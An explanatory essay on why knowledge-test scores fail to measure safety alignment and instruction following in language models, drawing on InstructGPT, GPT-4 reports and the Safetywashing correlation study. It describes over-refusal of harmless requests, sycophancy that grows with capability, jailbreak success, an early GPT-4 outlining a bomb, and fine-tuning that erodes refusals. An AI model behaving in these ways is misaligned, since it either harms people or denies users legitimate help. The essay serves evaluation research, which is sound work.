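# What Knowledge Tests Leave Unmeasured: Safety Alignment and Instruction Following in Language Models

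## Knowledge tests, safety training and instruction following

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Researchers and developers often compare these models by the percentage of questions they answer correctly on a fixed test. This percentage is a fair measure of what a model can recall, but researchers need other tests to find out whether the model declines to help with a fraud, answers a harmless question that sounds alarming, or keeps to a word limit.

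Suppose a research group publishes a new method of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. On a test of 10,000 four-choice questions, the original model got 68% right and the fine-tuned model gets 71%. The paper reports no other test. The result supports the narrow claim that, with the same prompts and grading, the fine-tuned model answers more of these questions correctly. Luck in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap that wide, so readers can reasonably expect some gain on similar questions in similar subjects.

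The test score doesn't show what else the fine-tuning may have changed. Fine-tuning adjusts the same numerical weights that produce all of a model's behaviour, so it can affect more than the model's answers to test questions. If the original model declined 95 out of 100 requests for help with crimes, the new one may decline 95, or 40. It may also have started to refuse harmless questions, or to answer in English when the user wants French. The score would be 71% in each case, because the test contains no harmful requests and hardly any instructions beyond picking a letter. The research group has made no mistake, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from a three-point gain that the model is better overall and deploy it to customers.

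### The two stages of training

Knowledge and behaviour can diverge like this partly because developers train them at different times. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and its weights gradually change to predict the next word better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta's largest model had 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Roughly half of the text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and multilingual text. After pre-training, a model has absorbed many facts but does not yet follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on web pages.

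In the second stage, post-training, people write good answers to sample requests and the developers fine-tune the model on them. People or programs then compare the model's own answers, and further training favours the better ones. During this stage the model learns to treat a sentence as a request and to refuse some requests. Meta also built its safety measures into the model at this stage, although it had tried to filter out websites with unsafe content before pre-training.

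OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that this second stage used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, and described it as unlocking abilities that the model already had. More recently, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, found that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. So for skills such as mathematics and programming, it is too simple to say that a model gains its knowledge in pre-training and then only learns how to behave in post-training.

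Post-training seems to change little about where models store plain facts, at least in small models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded each model's internal state while it judged a true statement, such as one that places Paris in France. Then they had it judge a false statement, such as one that places Seattle in France, and copied in pieces of the recorded state, one position at a time. If a copied piece pushed the verdict from false towards true, that position evidently carried some of the fact. The resulting maps of these positions were almost identical for the two versions, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

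Refusals rose from 21 of 100 harmful prompts in the pre-trained version to 98 in the post-trained version, while neither version declined more than 1 of 100 harmless prompts. The evidence is limited because the statements were very simple and because Du and colleagues counted a refusal whenever an answer opened with a phrase such as "I can't". This crude counting could shift either refusal figure, though hardly by enough to close a gap of 77 points. Refusals therefore come mostly from post-training. A knowledge test mostly measures what the model learned in pre-training, although Du and colleagues also found that post-training adds some new internal representations of facts.

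### The main knowledge tests and their present standing

Knowledge-intensive question answering means tests whose questions have a known correct answer that depends mainly on facts or expertise, and which researchers score by accuracy. Five names come up again and again:

- MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020): nearly 16,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
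- MMLU-Pro (2024): a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, as LLM Reference's *MMLU PRO* describes it.
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions, with a "Diamond" subset of 198 that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not.
- SimpleQA: short factual questions with no options to choose from, whose answers OpenAI sorts into correct, incorrect and not attempted.
- Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level academic questions, some of them with images.

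GPQA fits the definition least well because its makers wanted questions that test reasoning more than recall. Developers still report it alongside the others.

MMLU is no longer informative for the strongest models, although Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) still describes it as a frequent headline indicator of general knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, cite scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers call such a test saturated. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which studies how benchmarks age, uses the term when the differences between top models fall within statistical error and scores approach the attainable maximum.

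MMLU-Pro and GPQA are also being retired. In January 2026 VentureBeat reported that the Intelligence Index, a widely watched composite ranking of models, had dropped MMLU-Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, removed GPQA Diamond in September. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard now closed to new models, the top three score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and a single question is worth about half a point. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) goes further and says it is obsolete to test models with text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can finish in a few hours.

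SimpleQA needed repair for a different reason. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in its answer key, an unbalanced mix of topics and repetitive questions, and they produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. That set remains in use, and Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* lists a prompt revision as late as August 2026. Scores are rising here too. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

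In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed the original Humanity's Last Exam from the Intelligence Index and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% overall, scoring 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on reasoning and 50% on knowledge, so both models were weaker at recall. The Index's other knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 open questions and a separate score for not making up answers. Together the two tests make up 25% of the Index, and the rest covers office work, programming and science.

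The new ranking is still not a reliable measure of how models behave. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the Index, none of which tests refusals. IFBench, which tests instruction following, is run separately. The nearest thing to a safety check is a set of workflow tasks, worth 5% of the total, in which a model gets no credit if it violates a guardrail along the way.

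The retired tests are still somewhat useful for less capable models. Across the 127 models that LLM Reference tracks, MMLU-Pro scores run from 20.0 to 91.8, so the test still separates weak models from middling ones. A paper about a small or compressed model can reasonably report its MMLU-Pro score, and the conclusions it can draw are the same as in the invented case above.

### Knowing, obeying and declining

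Safety alignment is the trained tendency to avoid causing or assisting harm. Researchers most often test one part of it, the refusal of harmful requests, and report a refusal rate, which is the share of a stated set of requests that the model declines. Instruction following is carrying out a legitimate instruction, including its constraints on form, length and content. Both differ from knowledge and from each other, as three small prompts show.

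A model asked for the capital of Australia in one lower-case word might reply with a full sentence about Canberra and its founding in 1913. The fact is right, but the model has not followed the instruction. Most graders of a knowledge test would still give it full marks.

If a user asks for a text message of under 30 words that passes for a bank's and gets the reader to type in a password, a model that returns 28 fluent, persuasive words has met every constraint and helped with a fraud. This is why the definition includes the word "legitimate", and why a high score for following constraints is no evidence of safety. OpenAI noted in 2022 that training a model to follow users' instructions may also make it easier to misuse, so the model must also learn to refuse certain instructions.

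Finally, some models refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, when a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux laptop, a model might reply that it cannot assist with killing. That reply is harmless but unhelpful. The same model might well pick the correct command on a multiple-choice exam.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in January 2022, made clear how much users care about the second stage of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained, and had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank alternative answers from the models. First they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the example answers, for about 13,000 prompts. Then they trained a separate reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts to predict which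 answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% (± 3%) of the time. They still preferred it 71% (± 4%) of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

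Superior recall is unlikely to explain the small model's win, because smaller models typically hold less knowledge of the world, as OpenAI later noted of its own SimpleQA results. The customers' prompts also make this explanation unlikely, since only about 15% were question answering and nearly half asked for a piece of writing. InstructGPT at first even did worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing pre-training text back into the training.

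Human preference for a model's outputs is not a measure of its safety. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

InstructGPT compared models with and without the second stage. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compared models whose second stage used different examples. Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained model, LLaMA 13B, separately on each of a dozen datasets. The model scored 49.7% on MMLU after training on SuperNI, a collection of academic language tasks with written instructions, and 49.3% after training on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. GPT-4 also compared each version's answers to 805 open-ended instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The SuperNI version won 4.2% of these comparisons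 and the ShareGPT version won 70.5%.

The two models look equal on MMLU alone. Part of the gap in the other column probably comes from the judge's bias, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to rate long and varied answers higher, and the sample answers in ShareGPT are about nine times as long as those in SuperNI. But a model that answers a request for a letter with a few words has also failed to do what was asked.

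Scoring doesn't depend on taste when a program can check the answers. IFEval works this way, using instructions such as a minimum number of words. The Llama Team reported that Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger model from Mistral, scored higher than Llama 3 8B on MMLU, 76.9 to 69.4. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B scored higher, 80.4 to 72.7.

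## How a knowledge score is computed and what it leaves out

A knowledge test might include the four-choice question "Which planet has the shortest day? A) Earth, B) Jupiter, C) Mars, D) Venus." The answer key holds the letter B. A test program sends the question to the model in a prompt and needs one letter to compare with the key. It can get that letter from the model's probabilities or written answer.

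### From the prompt to a letter

The first procedure scores the model from its token probabilities, without having it write an answer. Given any text, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives 0.30 to B, 0.08 to A, 0.04 to D and 0.03 to C. The program records B, the highest of the four, and the model gets the mark. The program ignores the other 0.55, which went to tokens such as "The" or "I" that might open a sentence. The model would get the mark even if it might have begun "I'm sorry, but I can't" when left to write freely.

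*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes this method and a variant that scores the wording of each option instead of its letter. In the variant the model sees only the question, and the program computes how probable each option is as a continuation. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options would lose to short ones. To correct for this, the program takes logarithms and averages them over the option's T tokens:

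score of an option = (1/T) × Σ log P(token t | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Both versions need access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, therefore ranks options by probability for open-weight models and uses generated text for closed ones.

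The two procedures can give different results for the same model. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter with the highest probability to the answer the model then wrote. For Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written answer and 34.9% when scored by the most probable letter. Some of the mismatches were refusals, where the model wrote that it would not answer but one letter still had the highest probability. Larger models tended to be more consistent.

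In the second procedure, the model writes a response and a program searches it for an answer letter. Artificial Analysis's published prompt for GPQA and MMLU-Pro requires the last line of the response to have the form "Answer: A". The program looks for that form first. If it finds nothing, it tries eight other patterns in turn.

Suppose the model writes, "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, so the answer is B." This breaks the prompt's only formatting instruction. The main pattern doesn't match, and neither does the first fallback, which looks for a letter in a mathematical box. The second fallback looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, so it extracts B and the response gets full marks. Later patterns accept a letter followed by a full stop, or by almost any punctuation. This leniency is sensible for a measure of knowledge, since the response plainly gives the right answer. But it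 also causes errors, because the second fallback, as published, would extract J from "the answer is Jupiter" and mark a correct answer wrong.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a still more forgiving method for MMLU and similar tests. It first searches the response for the answer letter with a series of patterns, then uses a second language model to identify the letter. The second model's result overrides the patterns, so a correct answer gets credit in almost any intelligible phrasing.

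### Two averages over two sets of prompts

Let N be the number of test questions, aᵢ the letter extracted for question i, and kᵢ the letter in the key. Then

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = kᵢ]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two letters match and 0 otherwise. With 850 matches in 1,000 questions, accuracy is 0.85, or 85%. The formula discards everything else about the response, including its length, its language and whether the explanation made sense.

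A test of harmful compliance starts from M harmful requests. A person or a judge model (a language model that labels another model's answers) decides whether each response fulfils the request:

harmful compliance = (1/M) × Σ 1[response j fulfils request j]

Researchers often report the harmful compliance rate as the attack success rate. It is computed the same way as accuracy but over different prompts, so accuracy does little to restrict it. For example, suppose a model with 85% accuracy sits behind a filter that passes it exam questions and answers everything else with "I can't help with that." Accuracy is 85% and harmful compliance is zero. If the filter instead sends harmful requests to a second model that has had no safety training, accuracy is still 85%, but harmful compliance may be close to 100%.

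Two hypothetical models, P and Q, each answer 850 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, so they would tie on a knowledge leaderboard. Given 500 harmful requests, P refuses 490 (98%) and Q refuses 150 (30%). If each fulfils every request it does not refuse, P helps with 10 harmful requests and Q with 350.

Adding a few harmful requests to the exam would hardly help. If 20 of the 1,020 items were harmful requests and each refusal earned one mark, P would score about 85.3% and Q about 83.9%. Most readers would read the gap as a small difference in knowledge.

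A knowledge score gives some information about how often a model refuses and how much harm it could do, but it doesn't show whether a knowledgeable model will decline a harmful request. When the program scores written answers, a declined question earns no mark, so a model with 85% accuracy cannot have declined more than 15% of the questions. A high score therefore rules out frequent refusal of exam questions, but not of other requests. In practice, refusals seem to lower scores very little. Artificial Analysis notes that scores may drop when every available service for a proprietary model blocks a question, but calls the effect immaterial. A model that scores near chance on chemistry is also unlikely to give expert help with a poison, even if it is willing to try.

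Knowledge and safety might still rise together across real models, since these are not assembled from filters, but establishing such a correlation requires measuring both.

### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from law school admission to sommelier certification, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The average score across the exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the model's capability.

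Individual scores changed much more than the average. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell, by 5.5 points on average. AP Chemistry went from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Much of this is probably noise, because the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, a gain of 12 points is three more correct answers. The comparison is good evidence that average exam knowledge stayed about the same, but we can't conclude much from it about any one subject.

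OpenAI also set up the exams so that the ability to follow instructions hardly mattered. The prompts contained sample problems with worked explanations, a pattern that a pre-trained model can continue. In some runs the prompt also supplied "The answer is therefore" and an opening bracket, so the model only had to fill in the letter. OpenAI left the free-response questions out of the comparison because its method of sampling those answers probably gave an advantage to models that could follow instructions.

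GPT-4's behaviour changed during development. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* prints answers from an early version, which outlined how to make a bomb and refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version declined the first request and answered the second. OpenAI chose these examples to show improvement, so they don't show how often either version refused. The report's main safety figure, an 82% reduction in the tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content, compares GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 rather than with an earlier version of GPT-4. The report therefore has no refusal rate to set beside the 73.7% and 74.0%. The nearest substitute is the sharp rise in refusals that Du and colleagues counted in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

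Post-training also changed how well GPT-4's confidence matched how often its answers were right, which is much closer to knowledge. On a subset of MMLU, the two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Accuracy doesn't measure this change because it depends only on which option the model rates most likely, not on how far that option leads the others.

Researchers have since removed refusals from trained models with little change in their knowledge scores.

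### Which conclusions a score supports

Psychologists have long studied what an exam result lets us conclude about the person who took the exam, a problem they call validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their answer to AI. On this view, validity is a property of how someone uses a score, not of the test alone. The paper quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Nobody can therefore answer the question "Is MMLU valid?" without first specifying what they want to conclude from the score.

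Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether the conclusion is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A construct is an abstract property, such as mathematical reasoning, that they can measure only indirectly. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

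They illustrate this with three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score.

The narrowest claim based on a GPQA score is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The test measures this directly, but we still need to check that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings where someone wants to rely on it. GPQA does fairly well on coverage, since experts wrote the questions and outperform non-experts on them.

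The broader claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general requires criterion validity, meaning evidence that GPQA scores predict success on that wider task. Salaudeen and colleagues found no test of such predictions in the original GPQA paper and suggest comparing the scores with results on real graduate exams.

The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability, which is a construct. Defenders of this claim would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and can be distinguished from measures of other things, such as memorised facts. The second requirement is discriminant validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues consider unsettled for GPQA.

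A fourth claim, not among their examples, is that a model with a high GPQA score will decline harmful requests. GPQA does not measure the relevant criterion, the refusal rate on a stated set of requests, and it contains none of the usual signs of the relevant construct, safety alignment. The claim therefore has less support than the claim about general reasoning, for which answering hard science questions is at least partly relevant evidence.

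Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a test can be valid for predicting an outcome even when nobody understands why it does. People could therefore use knowledge scores to estimate refusal rates if the two were reliably linked, just as insurers use a driver's age to estimate risk. But someone would first have to measure refusals in many models to establish the link, then check that it still holds after the change in question, such as fine-tuning or compression. By then, it would usually be easier to measure the new model's refusals directly.

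Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. Let S be the observation that a fine-tuned model has kept its 85%. Then

odds of safe after seeing S = odds of safe before × P(S | safe) / P(S | unsafe)

If fine-tuning that destroys refusals leaves the knowledge score intact about as often as fine-tuning that preserves them, a stable score is almost no evidence that refusals survived. A collapse in the score would be more informative, because damage that broad probably affects other behaviour too. A stable score is still worth reporting because it can help rule out general damage to the model.

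Direct safety tests have to meet the same standard. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of counting harmful outputs when a model gives medical advice. The count may support a claim about medical advice. Whether it also supports a claim that the system is trustworthy depends on how many of the possible harms it captured. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a plain-language version for policymakers, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. It says the method applies to claims about risk as well as capability.

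For some risks, nobody has a trusted measure against which to check one that is easier to run. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same framework but leaves out criterion validity, because no established gold standard exists for the properties it examines. A knowledge score therefore could not be validated as a predictor of those properties.

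*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which slightly less than half of the benchmarks had no reported argument or evidence that they measured the intended concept.

### How much obedience a score captures

Knowledge tests also measure some instruction following, because a model has to recognise that it faces a question, choose among the options and give its choice in a form that the scoring program can read. Some models often fail to give a readable answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a pattern-matching program could not read 47.4% of the MMLU-Pro responses from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but only 1.3% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Under strict scoring, the Llama model's result would reflect its formatting as much as its knowledge.

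Strong models also fail to follow answer formats. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics puzzles, extracting answers more leniently raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The required format was more demanding than answering with a single letter, since one missing line could shift every later answer out of place.

Raw responses therefore contain some information about how well a model follows instructions, but how much of it reaches the score depends on the extraction rule. The choice of rule can even reverse a finding. *vSkipper* (2026) compared a model altered to skip some of its layers with the original on a set of school mathematics problems. The altered model scored 5.53 points lower than the original under one standard rule and 5.31 points higher under another. The first, more flexible rule takes the last number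 in the response. The altered model sometimes added a line stating its confidence, such as 95%, and the program then read 95 as the answer. The second, stricter rule accepts only a number straight after a marker, so it rejects "$21" because of the dollar sign. The original model broke that rule on about a fifth of the problems. A combined rule that applied the strict rule where possible and the flexible one otherwise avoided most errors of both kinds.

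*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one fixed set of mathematics responses with three rules and counted 1,159, 1,192 and 720 correct answers. The lowest count came from a loose rule that treated intermediate steps as final answers, so a lenient rule can lower a model's score.

Strict scoring counts wrong answers and badly formatted answers as the same failure, so a strict score alone can't show how well a model follows instructions. A model with a strict score of 70% may know 70% of the answers and always use the right format, or know all of them and use the right format 70% of the time. Researchers can separate the two by reporting a second number. *Intention Collapse* (2026) marks unreadable answers wrong and also reports the share of responses that ended in a single valid option. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the strict score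 as its main result and a lenient score only to identify which failures came from formatting.

Both practices are improvements and would be easy to adopt in any paper that scores written answers. But they still measure only whether a model follows one simple instruction, repeated in nearly identical words for thousands of questions. A model can follow that instruction reliably and still ignore a word limit, a request to answer in French, or a rule set ten messages earlier. Researchers can attach more varied instructions to knowledge questions, but the result is then a test of instruction following that uses exam material.

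### Declining to guess

Some newer knowledge tests score a model higher for abstaining, which looks like refusal, than for making up an answer. AA-Omniscience, the test of recall in the Intelligence Index, contains open questions on 42 topics. A judge model labels each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis explains that the net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for made-up ones and does neither for abstentions.

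Subtracting a point for each wrong answer changes what a model gains by guessing. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right, and a right answer scores one point. Under plain accuracy, a guess scores p on average and an unanswered question scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. With the penalty, a guess scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. A model that guesses between two equally likely dates gains nothing on average, and a model that guesses among four equally likely candidates loses half a point.

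A test with this rule measures something that accuracy misses and that matters to users who rely on a model for facts. But declining to guess is different from refusing to help with harm. When a model says it does not know an obscure botanist's year of birth, it lacks the fact and would mislead the user by inventing one. A model asked for a fraudulent bank message can write it, but declines because of what the user would do with the text. More knowledge would let the model answer the question about the botanist, but would not remove its reason to refuse the bank message. In dangerous subjects, more knowledge may even strengthen the reason to refuse, because a better-informed model can do more harm.

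A model can show either behaviour without the other. It might admit ignorance about the botanist but still write the message, or refuse to write the message but confidently invent a date.

The labels in AA-Omniscience do not distinguish refusals made out of caution from admissions of ignorance. If an over-cautious model refused a harmless question about toxicology, the natural label would be "not attempted", the same as for a model that admitted it did not know, and the net score would treat both as neutral. A rise in abstentions from one version to the next could therefore mean that the model has become better at recognising what it does not know, or that it has started refusing harmless questions. To find out which, researchers would have to read the unanswered questions and the reasons the model gave.

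## Whether more capable models behave more safely

Knowledge tests contain no harmful requests, but their scores might still help predict how safely a model behaves. A model has to recognize a disguised request for a fraudulent message before it can refuse it, and it has to understand complicated instructions to follow them. More capable models should manage both more often. They also tend to come from developers that can afford thorough safety training. If safety and instruction following improve with capability for reasons like these, a high MMLU score suggests that a model is more likely to refuse harmful requests.

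*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more capable models score better on safety tests. The title is the paper's term for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. Scores on around half of the tests closely followed general capability, but scores on the refusal tests did not.

### One capability score from twelve tests

Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 open-weight chat models, ranging in size from Qwen1.5 0.5B to Falcon 180B. They used 12 capability tests, including MMLU, medical exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.

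They then reduced each model's 12 numbers to one. Suppose there were only two tests, and each model were a dot on a chart with one test on each axis. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line along the length of that cloud, the direction in which the models differ most. A model's position along the line is its capability score. With 12 tests the cloud has 12 dimensions, but the calculation is the same:

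capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j. The weights w spread the models out as far as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In practice, tests whose scores correlate with those of most other tests get more weight.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for Qwen1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ranking the models by MMLU alone gave a similar order, so a knowledge score was a decent stand-in for general capability. Oddly, the chat version of Llama 3 8B ranked above that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, although the pre-trained Qwen1.5 ranked well above the pre-trained Llama. Perhaps the chat models' scores partly reflect how they format answers.

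Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on each safety test, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

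Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 in this study. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. This threshold is sensible for a sample this small, because two unrelated rankings of 26 models would have a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 roughly 95% of the time.

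### Understanding harm and declining to help with it

The correlations for chat models vary enormously from one kind of safety test to another:

| What a higher score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers to expert questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
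| Answers that a judge model rates higher | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Better answers to multiple-choice safety questions | SafetyBench | 0.72 |
| Answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| More checkable instructions followed | IFEval | 0.58 |
| Less social bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Confidence that better matches accuracy | RMS calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
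| Fewer direct harmful requests fulfilled | HarmBench | −0.18 |
| Fewer jailbreaks that succeed | HarmBench with three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Less knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise moral problems, and on SafetyBench, which asks questions about safety. So the claim that better models understand harm better is right, at least for these models. The result is hardly surprising, since both benchmarks are close to knowledge tests with an unusual subject.

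HarmBench measures how models respond to requests for help with 410 behaviours that break laws or norms. Across 26 models, the correlation between MMLU scores and refusal of direct requests was −0.18, which is too close to zero to show a relationship in either direction. The correlations were slightly more negative for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, so the more capable models were, if anything, a little easier to jailbreak. A buyer who chose among these models by MMLU score would have learned almost nothing about which ones refuse harmful requests.

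Greater capability seems to help models follow simple instructions, but to help much less when a user tries to make them break the rules. Capability has a moderate correlation of 0.58 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. On RuLES, a set of 14 scenarios in which the model has to obey stated rules, the correlation was 0.42 when the rule was straightforward to keep and 0.16 when a user tried to trick the model into breaking it.

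The two most negative results mean different things. One shows worse behaviour, as more capable models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want, perhaps because they are better at working out what that is. The other comes from WMDP, which gives models lower scores for answering more questions about dangerous subjects correctly, so it mostly reflects that better models know more.

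Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability, while tests of propensity, or how a model tends to act, may not. They warn against trusting this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability. Their calibration results show why. The Brier score and the RMS calibration error are both used to measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the Brier score's correlation with MMLU accuracy was 0.96 and the RMS calibration error's was 0.20. The Brier score also contains a term that shrinks as an already accurate model becomes more accurate, so comparing models by Brier score amounts to comparing their accuracy.

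Developers report such tests as evidence of safety. The bias test BBQ includes some questions whose context makes the right answer clear. Its makers presented these as a question-answering contrast to the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using them as a safety metric.

### Capability or the developers' effort

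The high correlations may have little to do with understanding. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training. Capability and safety could rise together because developers worked on both, even if neither affected the other. If so, a developer that stopped the safety work would produce a more capable model that was no safer.

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 pre-trained models, most of which had no training to refuse. For direct HarmBench requests, the correlation was −0.66 instead of −0.18, so the more capable of these models were clearly less safe on this test. This may be partly because weak models fail at harmful requests as they do at other tasks, and a failed attempt counts as safe. Still, the result fits better with the idea that refusals depend on what developers do after pre-training, and that some do more than others, than with the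 idea that capability alone makes a model refuse.

The choice of models could also change the correlations. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the 26 are far from independent. Someone who wanted a particular result could also pick models with unusually strong or weak safety training. Computing the correlation within a single family could reduce the problem, because its members share a developer and much the same training recipe.

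Ren and colleagues respond mainly by explaining what they use the correlations for. They want to identify the safety problems that will probably shrink as models grow, so that safety researchers can work on the others. For that purpose, the reason a score has risen with capability matters less, provided that developers keep doing whatever raised it. Ren and colleagues also recommend rechecking the correlations as new training methods arrive. This is a fair answer for people deciding what to research, but it doesn't help someone who has one fine-tuned model and wants to know whether it still refuses harmful requests.

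### Differences between models and changes to one model

Even a perfect correlation across developers would not settle the question about the fine-tuned model. Suppose three developers each release a chat model and then fine-tune it on medical questions. The table below gives invented figures for accuracy on one medical exam and the refusal rate on one set of 500 harmful requests.

| Developer | Accuracy, original | Refusal rate, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Refusal rate, fine-tuned |
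|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| B | 72% | 84% | 75% | 55% |
| C | 84% | 96% | 87% | 72% |

The correlation between accuracy and refusals is exactly 1 among the three original models and also among the three fine-tuned models. Across all six models it is 0.49, which is not low by Ren and colleagues' standard. Yet every developer's fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3 points and cut refusals by 24 to 30.

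Refusals fell after fine-tuning for all three developers. A line fitted to only the original models, where refusals rise by about 1.1 points for each point of accuracy, would have predicted an increase of about 3 points.

It fails because A and C differ in many ways at once. C may have more money, better data and a larger safety team, and each of these could raise either number. Fine-tuning on medical questions changes only the weights, using examples that reward correct medical answers and never reward a refusal.

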